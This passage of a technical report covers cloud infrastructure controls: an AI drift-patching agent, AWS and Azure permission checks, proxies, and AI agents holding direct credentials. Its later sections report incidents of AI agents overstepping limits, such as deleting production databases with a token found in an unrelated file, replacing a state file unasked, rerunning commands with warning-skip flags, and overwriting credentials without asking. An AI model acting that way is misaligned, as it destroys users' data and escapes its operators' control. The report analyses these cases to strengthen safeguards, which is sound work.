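2. **Label each call.** The model classifies calls as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something, and identifies the resource. The call that opens port 5432, AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress, counts as an update to an existing security group.
3. **Work out what lasted.** Fixed rules reduce the calls for each resource to their net effect. If someone created a server and then adjusted it three times, NSync keeps only the creation, since it can look up the final settings later. Attaching a disk and detaching it again cancel out.
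4. **Write a patch.** An AI agent edits the Terraform code to describe the remaining changes.
5. **Check and revise.** A read-only tool lists the resources that still differ from the code and where the code describes them. Another tool lists the agent's edits and makes it reconsider whether each was correct and necessary. The agent revises the patch and checks again.

Yang and colleagues call the first three steps "intent identification", but the steps only describe what changed. NSync doesn't determine why the engineer opened the port.

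The agent can't test a patch by deploying it, since that could alter live systems. An ordinary Terraform plan is also a poor guide, because it shows how to make the infrastructure match the old code, which would undo the changes the agent is supposed to adopt. The read-only tool in step 5 makes the same comparison but lists what the code still lacks.

NSync also keeps a file of lessons for each project, such as how Terraform's name for a setting differs from the API's. The agent adds to it after successful runs and consults it in later ones.

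These checks don't require changes to live systems, but the agent also has a general tool for running commands. The paper doesn't mention a restriction that would stop it from running an apply. A team using this design could enforce one by giving the agent read-only credentials.

### How well NSync performed

Yang and colleagues tested NSync on 372 cases in five public Terraform projects of 47 to 1,930 resources each. They compared it with a general agent that could edit files and run commands but had none of NSync's special tools. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

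| Measure | General agent | NSync without past lessons | NSync with past lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on one try | 49% | 76% | 80% |
| Correct at least once in three tries | 71% | 95% | 97% |
| Average tokens (units of text) processed | 0.69 million | 0.40 million | 0.47 million |

The one-try figure is the better guide to everyday use. The researchers could tell which of three patches was correct by comparing them with the right answer, which a team with real drift would not have. At 80 per cent, one patch in five is wrong. Past lessons helped on average, but in one project they lowered the one-try result from 70 to 65 per cent.

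The read-only comparison tool contributed most. In tests on one project, removing it cut the success rate within three tries from 98 to 60 per cent, while removing the self-review cut the rate to 81 per cent. Most of the remaining failures occurred when the agent imported resources, for example because it put the two halves of an identifier in the wrong order.

The cases were easier than they may appear, because in 127 of the 372 the correct response was to leave the code alone. The researchers had made a change in those cases and then reversed it. A program that never edited anything should therefore score 34 per cent. Yang and colleagues don't report results for these cases separately, but if NSync got all of them right, its one-try success rate on the 245 cases that needed a patch was only about 70 per cent.

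The drift was also artificial. For most cases, the researchers took a description of a maintenance task from AWS's own library of procedures and had a language model write an altered version of the Terraform code. They then deployed that version from a separate workspace, so the original code and state file didn't reflect the change. This gave them an exact answer to compare each patch with, and the API calls and live resources were real. But nobody made the changes by hand in a console, and this leaves several things untested:

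- An engineer in an outage may try three fixes, abandon two and forget to clean up, while a colleague changes something else.
- Every change in the test had a known description in Terraform, because the researchers began with one. They also left out tasks whose results Terraform could not import or reverse.
- Adopting the change was always the right answer.

The last point matters most for security. Yang and colleagues assume that the code should reflect every change NSync finds, and they leave the choice between adopting and reverting to future work. Many of their cases tighten security, but a few weaken it. One removes authentication from a notification service, which lets anyone access it, and NSync counts as successful if it copies that change into the code.

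The general agent often failed because it concluded that applying the existing code would solve the problem. This was a mistake under the test's rules, but it would have been the right way to handle a database port open to the internet.

### Does adoption bring the change under the policy gate?

Adoption puts the change in a pull request, where colleagues can review it and the policy gate can check it. By then the change has taken effect, and the gate may not detect it.

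Suppose NSync adds the open port to the code. In the evaluation, a patch was correct if Terraform's plan then proposed only imports. AWS's example policy for sensitive ports checks only security groups and rules that the plan would create or update, so there would be nothing to check after an accurate patch. The pull request would pass the policy check, and the open port would become part of the approved code.

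A policy can catch this only if it checks the settings themselves, including those of resources that Terraform would import or leave unchanged. A team can scan the code for these settings. It can also run its policies on the live resources before anyone writes a patch, which HCP Terraform now allows for the unmanaged resources it finds.

Even if the gate rejects the patch, the port stays open, because the change is already live and the rejection only keeps it out of the code. Someone should close the port without waiting for the review. If Terraform can detect the extra rule, applying the unchanged code will remove it. Otherwise someone may have to delete the rule directly, which is itself an out-of-band change.

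GitLab prefers to undo the change and then reintroduce it through the pipeline, which avoids most of these problems. The plan then contains a real creation or update, so the gate can block the change before it takes effect again. This works well for a firewall rule that somebody needs in a narrower form.

Reverting the change would remove the six extra servers and could bring back the outage, so the team has to keep them running while the gate checks the new code. If the servers break a rule, such as a limit on cost or machine type, the team needs a temporary exception until it replaces them with something that complies.

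## Which checks apply to a change whatever route it takes?

The provider's permission checks and any limits an organisation adds at the API apply to every route. On AWS, these controls can't specifically block a firewall rule that opens port 5432 to the internet, because the information AWS uses to evaluate them doesn't include the port or address range. But they can refuse firewall changes from everyone except the pipeline, so that all such changes must pass the policy gate.

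### How AWS decides on a request

Suppose an engineer uses the console to allow connections to port 5432 from 0.0.0.0/0. AWS first authenticates the request by checking that it comes from the holder of a valid credential. EC2, the AWS service that manages servers and their firewalls, then gathers the facts for the permission decision. AWS's *Can I do that with policy?* divides these facts into four parts: the caller, the action, the resource, and conditions such as the caller's network address or whether they signed in with a second factor.

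AWS then evaluates several kinds of policy, in an order described by AWS (2025):

1. It searches every applicable policy for a statement that explicitly denies the request. One such statement is enough to refuse it.
2. It checks the organisation's resource control policies (RCPs), which limit what anyone may do to the organisation's resources.
3. It checks the service control policies (SCPs), which limit what the organisation's own users and roles may do.
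4. It checks any policy attached to the resource itself. Storage buckets can have one, but security groups can't.
5. It checks the permissions of the user or role. If nothing there allows the engineer to add inbound rules, AWS refuses the request.
6. It checks the permissions boundary, an upper limit that an administrator can set for a particular user or role.
7. It checks the session policy, a further limit that can apply to temporary credentials.

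SCPs, RCPs and boundaries never grant anything. For a resource without a policy of its own, AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes the result as an intersection. For the firewall change, this means:

permitted actions = (role's permissions ∩ boundary ∩ session policy ∩ SCPs) − explicit denials

If the organisation hasn't set a boundary or a session policy, that term drops out.

A resource's own policy can allow actions that the boundary doesn't include. A bucket's policy, for example, does this when it grants access directly to one session of a role. An explicit denial still overrides that grant, so an organisation that wants a limit to hold everywhere should write it as a denial instead of just leaving the action off a list.

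### Organisation-wide limits and their exemptions

An SCP applies to all users and roles in an organisation's member accounts, including each account's root user, who otherwise has full access. An engineer with full administrator permissions can't override it. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* lists several exemptions:

- The management account, from which a company runs its whole AWS organisation, is exempt.
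- So are service-linked roles, which AWS services use to act on a customer's behalf. AWS's own autoscaler normally uses one.
- Outside users are exempt if a resource's policy lets them in directly. A vendor who takes on a role in the customer's account is not, because that role belongs to the account.

RCPs do cover outside users, but only for certain services. AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* lists storage buckets, encryption keys and stored secrets among them, but not security groups, so an RCP has no effect on the port 5432 example.

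These limits also depend on whoever controls the management account. If they switch SCPs off for the organisation, AWS detaches every SCP, and switching SCPs on again doesn't reattach them.

### Why AWS can't refuse only the dangerous rule

A condition in an AWS policy can use only the information that the service supplies for that action. For adding an inbound rule to a security group, AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon EC2* lists the group's identifier, tags, VPC and region, and any tags on the new rule. It doesn't list the port, protocol or permitted addresses. AWS confirms that no service control policy (SCP) can block rules that open port 22 to 0.0.0.0/0, and the same applies to port 5432.

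An SCP can still restrict who can change firewalls. AWS re:Post's *Restricting security group modifications in production using AWS service control policies* gives an example policy that lets only the security team edit production firewalls. In its test, AWS refuses a request from an employee outside that team to open port 8080 to a range of internal addresses, and accepts the same request from the security team. The policy can't take into account how risky a change is, so it blocks the first request, which is fairly harmless, but would let a member of the security team open port 5432 to the whole internet.

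AWS recommends detecting such rules after someone has created them. AWS's *vpc-sg-port-restriction-check* documents an AWS Config rule that periodically looks for ports open to every IPv4 or IPv6 address. It checks ports 22 and 3389 unless the team specifies others, so a team with a PostgreSQL database has to add 5432. AWS also suggests a small program that removes a bad rule automatically. Both work whatever route the change took, but the port stays open until the bad rule is removed.

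### Azure, Google Cloud and Kubernetes

When someone creates or updates a resource in Azure, Resource Manager compares the requested settings with the organisation's rules in Azure Policy. It rejects the request if a rule with the "deny" effect matches. Such a rule can block a firewall change that opens port 5432 to the internet, even if an engineer with full permissions makes it in the web portal. Administrators can exempt particular resources or whole subscriptions, and the rule doesn't close ports that were already open when they introduced it.

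Google Cloud's organisation policies also restrict how people may configure resources. Google supplies ready-made restrictions, and administrators can write their own for resource types that support custom restrictions. Datadog recommends a ready-made one that prevents people from creating service account keys, a common type of long-lived direct credential.

When the Kubernetes API server receives a request to create, change or delete an object, it authenticates the request, checks the caller's permissions, and then runs a series of checks called admission control. These checks can read the whole proposed object, and any of them can reject the request. A team can run OPA rules here, so it can use the same rule language in the pipeline and the cluster. Admission control covers only Kubernetes objects, so it doesn't run when an engineer edits a database's firewall in the AWS console, even if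 an application in the cluster uses that database.

### The firewall example on each route

The table shows which checks run when someone opens port 5432 to the internet in an AWS member account, and whether each check could block the change. "All or nothing" means the check could block every new inbound rule from that caller or for that security group, but could not block only the dangerous one.

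| Route | OPA gate in the pipeline | Caller's permissions | SCP | RCP | CloudFormation hook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline running Terraform | Runs; can refuse | Runs; all or nothing | Runs; all or nothing | Doesn't cover firewalls | Doesn't run |
| Console | Doesn't run | Runs; all or nothing | Runs; all or nothing | Doesn't cover firewalls | Doesn't run |
| Script with direct credentials | Doesn't run | Runs; all or nothing | Runs; all or nothing | Doesn't cover firewalls | Doesn't run |
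| Emergency role | Doesn't run | Runs; has to allow firewall repairs | Runs; has to allow firewall repairs | Doesn't cover firewalls | Doesn't run |

Only the OPA gate can block this rule, and that gate runs on only one route. On Azure, a deny rule could block the change on all four routes, unless the organisation had exempted the database or its subscription.

### CloudFormation hooks cover fewer routes than they seem to

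The last column covers the "proactive controls" in AWS Control Tower, a service for governing many accounts at once. These controls check resources before deployment, using CloudFormation hooks, which are checks that run before CloudFormation creates or changes a resource. AWS's *Proactive controls* warns that they may not affect changes made through the console, the API, software libraries or other infrastructure-as-code tools. Terraform's standard AWS plugin calls each service directly, so a hook doesn't check its changes.

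Hooks can also check requests to AWS's Cloud Control API, a common interface for managing many types of resources. This extends the checks to tools that use the API, but not to the console's firewall form or the ordinary EC2 commands, which don't use it.

In December 2024, AWS published a way to close the gap by combining a hook with an SCP that denies requests to create, change or delete resources unless they come through CloudFormation. The published SCP covers storage buckets, but a team could add the calls that change firewalls. AWS would then refuse the console edit. If the engineer put the same rule in a CloudFormation template, the hook could read the port and address range and stop the deployment.

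This combination comes close to an OPA gate that nobody can avoid. It covers an engineer who deploys from a laptop, because the hook runs at AWS instead of in the pipeline. But it works only for resources that CloudFormation supports, and a team that uses Terraform's standard plugin would have to change tools. Emergency repairs would also have to go through CloudFormation unless the SCP exempted the emergency role, and that exemption would let anyone using the role bypass the gate.

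### What a rule loses when it moves from the plan to the API

A team that moves its rules from the pipeline to the API loses the view of the whole change, as well as the port and address range. OPA's example scoring rule rejects a plan with 30 new servers, but if a script creates the same servers with 30 separate requests, AWS evaluates each request separately, and none looks unusual on its own. In Atlassian's accident, too, the warning sign was the number of deletions.

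The pipeline gate rejects a plan before Terraform changes anything. But if AWS rejects a request during an apply, Terraform has often already made other changes and doesn't undo them, so the infrastructure can end up half-changed.

An API request doesn't include the pull request, the reviewers' comments or the reason for the change. Tags can supply some of this context. For example, a policy can treat a security group tagged "production" more strictly, but then the organisation has to control who can edit the tags. Tags on a new firewall rule are less useful, because AWS enforces policies about them only if the request includes tags, so someone could avoid the policy by leaving them out.

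The available conditions also vary between actions. An SCP can restrict which types of server people launch, but it can't restrict how much memory they give a new Lambda function. A team therefore has to check whether AWS can enforce each of its pipeline rules, and some rules will have to stay in the pipeline.

API-level checks cover more routes than pipeline checks, and they also prevent a request from changing after it is checked. AWS evaluates the request at the moment of the change, whereas a pipeline can check one plan and then compute and apply a new one.

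### Leaving the pipeline as the only way in

AWS can check who is making a firewall change but not which port it opens, so an organisation can use an SCP to deny these changes to every role except the pipeline's. Engineers can still read settings, but anyone who wants to open a port has to propose the change in code. The OPA gate then checks the port and address range.

The denial has to cover every way of achieving the same result. Besides adding a new rule, an engineer could edit an existing one or attach the database to another security group that is already open to the internet. The organisation also has to stop people from taking on the pipeline's role themselves or removing the policy check from the pipeline, since either would let them use the permitted role without passing the gate.

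In *Moeve*, Martínez Hernández describes a similar arrangement at the energy company Moeve, where he is head of cloud governance. Employees have only read access under their own identities. To deploy something, they use a small command-line tool that assumes a role with more permissions and submits a template to CloudFormation. Hooks there check the template against policy, even though the employee has deployed it from a terminal without using a pipeline.

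Moeve's hooks have two deliberate exemptions. They ignore the group of resources that contains the hooks, because a faulty hook could otherwise block its own repair. Teams can also mark an existing resource in a template so that a hook skips it during updates, which keeps old applications working. The published hook doesn't check who added the mark, so reviewers have to notice any misuse. Martínez Hernández reports fewer manual errors and more consistent deployments but gives no figures.

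### Google's safe proxies

Google applies the same idea to the systems that run its own services. Under a project called Zero Touch Prod, every change to these systems must come from automation, pass a software check beforehand, or go through an audited emergency procedure. Engineers who need to run a command send it to a safe proxy, a program that checks the command and then has it carried out for them. Google gives the example of an engineer who wants to stop a running job:

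1. The engineer types the usual command with a prefix that sends it to the proxy.
2. The proxy logs the request and checks that the engineer belongs to a group that may use this tool.
3. Because the command is sensitive, the proxy waits for someone in a second group to approve it.
4. The proxy runs the command and returns the result.

Outside emergencies, the target system refuses administrative commands that don't come from the proxy.

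A proxy can check things that AWS's permission policies can't. Google (2024) says its remote-login proxies can base decisions on a command's arguments. A similar proxy in front of AWS could refuse a firewall command that contained port 5432 and 0.0.0.0/0 but allow one with a single office address.

Proxies can also limit how fast changes happen. Atlassian connected the first customer's report to its deletion script about 75 minutes after the script started. If the deletions had gone through a proxy that allowed one a minute, the script would have deleted about 75 sites by then instead of 883.

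Someone who takes over a proxy with powerful permissions of its own could do a lot of damage. Google's proxies forward the identity of the person making the request and don't carry out commands under a role of their own. A deployment pipeline usually does have broad permissions of its own, so an organisation that closes the other routes also makes the pipeline's credential more valuable to a thief.

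A few Google teams that work on low-level infrastructure can still log in to machines with a colleague's approval. If engineers are locked out of Google's systems, they can log in without approval, using keys kept offline on tamper-resistant hardware. Google also wrote in 2024 that some services needed more time to adopt its latest controls.

### Would fewer mistakes make up for slower repairs?

Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13 per cent of the outages the company evaluated, according to a talk by two of its engineers (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019). To reach this estimate, Google set criteria for the kinds of outage the project might affect, applied them to a sample of its written reviews of past outages, and extrapolated the result to all of its reviews.

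The estimate is a judgement about what would have happened, not a comparison of outages before and after the change. It doesn't separate outages that Google could have prevented from ones it could only have made less severe. The talk refers to 13 per cent of outages "in scope", so the share of all outages may be lower. Google is also unusual in having its own infrastructure and many engineers to build tools for it.

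Czapiński and Wolafka also explain why the problem grows with a company's size. They assume that each engineer with dangerous access has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a major outage. For n engineers, the chance of at least one is:

P(at least one major outage) = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is about 1.4 per cent for a team of 14 and about 75 per cent for 100 such teams, with 1,400 engineers. The 0.1 per cent is only an illustration, but the calculation shows why a risk that seems acceptable to each team may be unacceptable to the company.

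The main drawback is slower repair. Neither account from Google includes how long engineers wait for approvals, but we can roughly estimate how much delay would cancel out the benefit. Suppose the restrictions prevented 13 per cent of outages completely, and these were of average length. Total downtime would be unchanged if the remaining outages became about 15 per cent longer, because 0.87 × 1.15 ≈ 1. That is nine extra minutes for a one-hour outage. If some of the 13 per cent were only made less severe, a shorter delay would cancel out the benefit.

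Delivery times in the DORA survey suggest that many teams would exceed nine minutes if every repair had to go through their ordinary pipeline. But this calculation exaggerates the problem, because engineers can end many outages without changing the infrastructure, and a break-glass role can shorten the wait for the others. It also leaves out the security benefit, and preventing the exposure of one customer database could justify a good deal of extra downtime.

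New controls also bring new problems. For its proxy, Google lists maintenance work, mistakes in the proxy's rules, and resistance from engineers who want to connect directly. If the approval service is down, an engineer can ask to proceed alone by giving a written reason, which should alert the security team. If the proxy itself is down, the engineer can request temporary direct access. A mistake in an SCP can be particularly disruptive because it may also block the people trying to fix it. AWS strongly advises testing each SCP on a few accounts before applying it to the whole organisation.

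A company can measure whether its engineers are using the emergency route to avoid the controls. Czapiński and Wolafka suggest tracking how often people use emergency procedures without an emergency, how many people have direct access to production, and how many requests the safety checks reject. Google says emergency access to its most sensitive systems is "exceedingly rare" but doesn't publish a count. Google's security team reviews each use and looks for improvements that would make the next use unnecessary.

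### How many organisations use these limits

No source measures how many organisations allow infrastructure changes only through their pipelines. The closest published figures, from Datadog in November 2026, cover data perimeters, which are rules that allow access to cloud resources only from trusted accounts or networks. Their main purpose is to limit where a stolen credential can be used.

| How organisations set up a data perimeter on AWS | 2025 | 2026 |
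|---|---|---|
| Any of the methods below | 40% | 55% |
| Policies on storage buckets | 33% | 47% |
| Policies on private connections to AWS services | 13% | 19% |
| SCPs | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| RCPs | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover organisations that had at least one bucket, private connection, SCP or RCP. Most of the growth came from rules on individual resources, which someone has to set up again for each new bucket. Few organisations had a rule that covers many accounts, although 96 per cent used AWS Organizations, which makes SCPs and RCPs possible.

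Datadog's figures of 2.3 and 0.4 per cent count only SCPs and RCPs that contain at least one of a set of conditions about the account, organisation or network involved in a request. An SCP that lets only the pipeline's role change firewalls would usually name that role instead, so it wouldn't count. The condition in AWS's SCP for forcing changes through CloudFormation isn't in the set either. So the share of organisations that restrict infrastructure changes with SCPs could be much higher than 2.3 per cent.

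A data perimeter also does little to prevent most of the out-of-band changes described so far, because an engineer who opens port 5432 from the office with their own credentials is a trusted person on a trusted network. The perimeter is more useful against someone who copies the pipeline's key and uses it from home, if the policy accepts that key only from the pipeline's network.

Datadog also found that 14 per cent of organisations run servers in their management account, up from 9 per cent in 2025. SCPs don't apply there, so an organisation can't use one to reserve those servers' firewall changes for its pipeline, even if it does so in its other accounts.

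## Would an AI agent with direct credentials face any check before its change?

When an AI agent calls a cloud provider's API directly, the provider always checks that the agent's credential permits the request. Often nothing checks what the change would do, because the pipeline's policy gate doesn't run and the checks that could take its place are optional.

### An agent's firewall change, step by step

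An AI agent consists of a language model, which only produces text, and software that carries out the actions the model proposes. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a reporting tool can't reach the company's PostgreSQL database on AWS. The agent finds that the firewall is blocking the tool and proposes opening port 5432 to every address.

1. The agent software may run the command at once, ask the engineer to approve it, or compare it with a list of forbidden commands.
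2. The command uses a credential from the machine, such as the engineer's current session or a key stored in a file.
3. AWS checks whether that credential permits new inbound rules for this security group, and whether an organisation-wide limit forbids them. It can't take the port or address range into account, whoever is calling.
4. AWS applies the rule, with no waiting period.

The OPA gate doesn't run, because nobody generated a plan. The audit log records the change under the credential's identity, so a command an agent runs in an engineer's session can look just like one the engineer typed.

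| Possible check | Who controls it | What it judges |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions to the agent | The user and the maker of the agent software | The content, but the model may not follow them |
| Approval prompt | Usually the user | The content, if the person reads and understands the command |
| Command filter | The user or the maker of the agent software | The wording of the command |
| Policy gate in the pipeline | The team that runs the pipeline | The content, but it doesn't run |
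| Permissions of the credential | Whoever issues credentials or manages the account | The right to make the change |
| API-level rules | The organisation's cloud administrators | On AWS, mostly the right to make the change; on Azure, often the content |
| Delay or undo | The provider, or the customer if it is a setting | Neither |

The first three checks exist only on the agent's side. If someone starts the agent with them switched off, AWS receives the same request and handles it the same way.

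A delay gives people time to reverse a change but doesn't stop it. That works well for deletions but would do little for the open port, because attackers could connect as soon as the rule took effect.

### Approval prompts and command filters

With an approval prompt, a person can see that the proposed command opens port 5432 to the whole internet and refuse it, which AWS's permission policies can't do. Kiro, an AWS coding agent, normally needs two people to sign off before it pushes a change, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*.

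But the prompt shows only the command, without a plan of what it would change. A deletion request may identify the resource only by a long ID, so the reader can't tell whether it is a scratch disk or the main customer database. Atlassian's reviewers had a similar problem with their list of IDs.

Someone who approves dozens of harmless commands an hour is also unlikely to study each one. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which only 48 per cent always checked AI-generated code before committing it. The survey covers code rather than commands, and it comes from SonarSource, which sells a code-checking tool.

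A command filter can judge a command only by what it looks like. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language news report, relays a developer's account of an accident in July 2026. The developer had connected Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands by itself. The agent used Prisma, a database tool, to compare two versions of the database's structure. Prisma empties a scratch database before making this comparison, and the agent had named the live database as the scratch one. The reset affected all 22 tables, including users and reviews, and backups restored only part of the data.

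A filter for words such as "delete" would have let this command through, since its name suggested a harmless comparison. API-level rules wouldn't have stopped it either, because the agent was connected directly to the database and made no control-plane call for the provider to check. Only the database account's permissions could have stopped it.

Warnings written for people can also fail with agents. When a command needs confirmation but nobody is at the keyboard, the tool's error message often includes the option that skips the warning. Prisma reports that agents tend to run the command again with that option. It cites a case where a request about a single database field ended with the loss of 87 tables.

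### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. The company's founder, Crane, described the accident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. To do so, it looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

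PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services. Crane writes that nobody at the company knew it could also delete storage. The agent sent a single request, and Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume with the production database. This took nine seconds. The deletion also removed the volume's backups, and the newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

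*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, describes the same sequence of events. The API treated the agent's request like one from a deployment pipeline. Deleting the volume in Railway's web dashboard would have left 48 hours to undo it, but the older API function that the agent called had no such delay.

The two sides disagree about the token. Crane complains that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers narrower tokens, limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, and that this token had the widest scope available. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

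Both have a point. A token limited to staging would presumably have prevented the deletion. But the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists limit which part of the account can be accessed, not which operations are allowed, so a token for managing production web addresses might still have been able to delete the production database. By his description, only a separate method for outside apps acting on a user's behalf offers finer permissions.

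PocketOS had also given the agent written safety rules. When asked afterwards why it had deleted the volume, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and it quoted a rule against destructive commands. This reply, which news reports called a confession, is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation after the event whether or not it is accurate. The quoted rule was about Git, the version-control system, and didn't mention cloud storage. Crane doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. The accident supports his statement that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

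PocketOS first restored the three-month-old copy, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the missing data. The recovery came about two days after the deletion, though Railway's chief executive told ABC News that it took 30 minutes after he and Crane connected (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and its ordinary backups had only appeared unavailable.

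Railway then changed its API so that people can undo a volume deletion for 48 hours, as in the dashboard. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced this on 1 May. The company also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to review how customers create tokens. The new delay protects against careless people and faulty scripts as well as agents, but someone has to notice the deletion within 48 hours.

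Crane wanted checks before the deletion, too. He called for a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner, and for tokens restricted to particular operations.

Railway has one API-level rule that resembles a ban on opening port 5432. Administrators can stop other members from creating public TCP proxies, which let outside computers connect to a service such as a database. Railway enforces this restriction in the API as well as the dashboard. Workspace administrators are exempt, so an agent that finds an administrator's token probably is too.

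### Two accounts of an outage at AWS

In mid-December 2025, customers in one of AWS's mainland China regions lost access to Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending. The Financial Times reported in February that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that Kiro, an AI agent, had caused it. According to The Decoder, the newspaper's four sources said engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

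Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It described a very limited event in a single service, caused by a misconfigured role, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. TechTarget points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted an environment. Amazon did reject the newspaper's further claim that a second outage had involved another of its AI tools.

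The newspaper's sources are anonymous and Amazon sells Kiro, so neither is an ideal source. But their accounts are compatible, and they largely agree about the checks. Kiro was working with its operator's permissions, which The Verge reports were broader than expected because of a human mistake. That left the permission check as the last barrier, and the role passed it.

Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but it doesn't say in its statement whether an engineer would have chosen to delete a live system to fix it.

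Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, but it doesn't specify whether the reviewer sees each change or only approves the access. If reviewers only approve access, a destructive change could still get through, just as it could when colleagues approve an emergency session without seeing a plan.

### An agent running Terraform without a pipeline

An agent can also run an infrastructure-as-code tool directly. Alexey Grigorev, who runs free online data engineering courses, describes such a case in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a new website on AWS. He put it in the same Terraform project as his course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent had advised him to keep them separate.

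Grigorev had recently changed computers, and Terraform's state file was still on the old one. Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure, so it began to create all of it again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates in AWS that needed to be cleaned up.

The agent began to delete the duplicates one by one. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the folder and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one. It then proposed letting Terraform remove everything it had created, because that would be "cleaner and simpler". This sounded sensible to Grigorev, so he let the agent go ahead. But the state file now listed the real course platform, so Terraform destroyed the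 platform's database, network and servers.

The command ran with automatic approval, so Terraform skipped the confirmation prompt. A plan would have listed the production database for deletion, and a pipeline rule against deleting databases would have rejected it. The only possible reviewer was Grigorev, who was watching the agent's messages but not a plan.

The automated backups disappeared with the database. AWS support found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held more than 1.9 million rows. Grigorev has since switched on deletion protection, which prevents the database from being deleted until someone turns the protection off. He has also stored backups outside Terraform's control and moved the state file to shared storage. The agent may no longer run commands, but it helps generate a plan, which Grigorev reads before he runs anything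 himself.

In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he argues that limiting an agent's access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command. His own accident supports this, since removing temporary resources with Terraform is normal and the command was dangerous only because of the state file it used.

### Do agents differ from people with the same keys?

The provider does not distinguish between an agent and an engineer who use the same key. Abdelwahab nevertheless argues that agents are riskier, because they act faster, take more steps and don't reliably understand that "production" and "staging" mean different things. He gives no figures, and Railway, whose chief executive called the agent a "rogue customer AI", had an interest in directing attention to it.

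Speed is the weakest of these arguments. A single deletion request works equally fast whoever sends it, and ordinary scripts can also delete a lot before anyone reacts, as Atlassian's did. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that Claude Code allegedly removed about 466 files a second from a developer's own machine, a rate any simple script could match. The more important difference is that an agent composes its commands as it goes, so engineers can't review them in advance as they can with a script.

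The number of actions matters more. AWS's Kiro team uses an agent to investigate alarms in its live systems, and Somarouthu (2026) reports in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* that 96.9 per cent of its tool calls only read information. About 31 in every 1,000 calls do more than read, though some may be as harmless as adding a comment to a ticket. At the same error rate, an agent that makes 100 times as many changes as an engineer will cause 100 times as many accidents. No published study appears to compare the error rates of agents and engineers for infrastructure changes.

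Agents may also use credentials that nobody meant them to have. When critics said that PocketOS had given its agent too much access, Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it", as Information Age reports. What an agent can do depends on every credential it can read:

agent's reach = P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ

Each P is the set of changes that one credential permits. At PocketOS, the agent's task concerned staging, but a forgotten token gave it access to the whole account. An engineer at the same computer would have had the same access, but most engineers wouldn't search unrelated files for a key, and one who did might wonder what it was for. Many organisations have old keys that still work, so a team that considers only the credentials it gave an agent may greatly underestimate what the agent can change.

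An agent that is unsure can ask its user, but it doesn't always do so. *Incident Report* (murphycrews) is an unconfirmed complaint from one Railway customer about the company's own agent, which Railway says presents destructive changes for review first. According to the customer, the agent couldn't read a service's stored credentials and assumed that they didn't exist. It then created new storage, overwrote the credentials and deployed the result without asking.

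Other cases are more favourable to agents. Grigorev's agent gave him good advice, which he rejected. In the July accident, the agent stopped and reported the damage before the developer noticed it. People also sometimes act without asking, as the Salesforce engineer did by using the emergency procedure when there was no emergency.

Some companies may soon have nobody available to answer an agent's questions. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal by Boris Tane, who has founded a company around the idea. Agents would respond to alarms first, fix what they can, and wake a person only when they are stuck. An approval prompt at three in the morning would either delay the repair or wake the engineer, which defeats the purpose, so a team that adopts the idea will be tempted to switch the prompt off.

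As a compromise, the Kiro team had its agent diagnose the problem and left the engineer on call only to read the diagnosis and choose what to do next. When an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent produced its diagnosis in under 14 minutes.

Nobody knows how often agents cause such accidents. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which AI agents did harm without an attacker. Cyera sells security products for AI systems, and its list is a selection of reported cases. The list doesn't give a rate, because nobody has counted the agents that worked with similar access and caused no harm. Dramatic accidents are also more likely to reach the news. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes one in which an agent reportedly wiped a finished television season from a production server.

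### When the answer is "none", "permission only" or "a real check"

| Answer | Conditions | What happens if the agent tries to open port 5432 to the internet |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent software doesn't ask, the credential permits everything in the account, and no API-level rule applies | The port opens |
| Permission only | The credential or an organisation-wide limit rules out some changes, but nothing examines the rest | The port opens if the agent may edit that firewall; otherwise AWS refuses any new rule, even a safe one |
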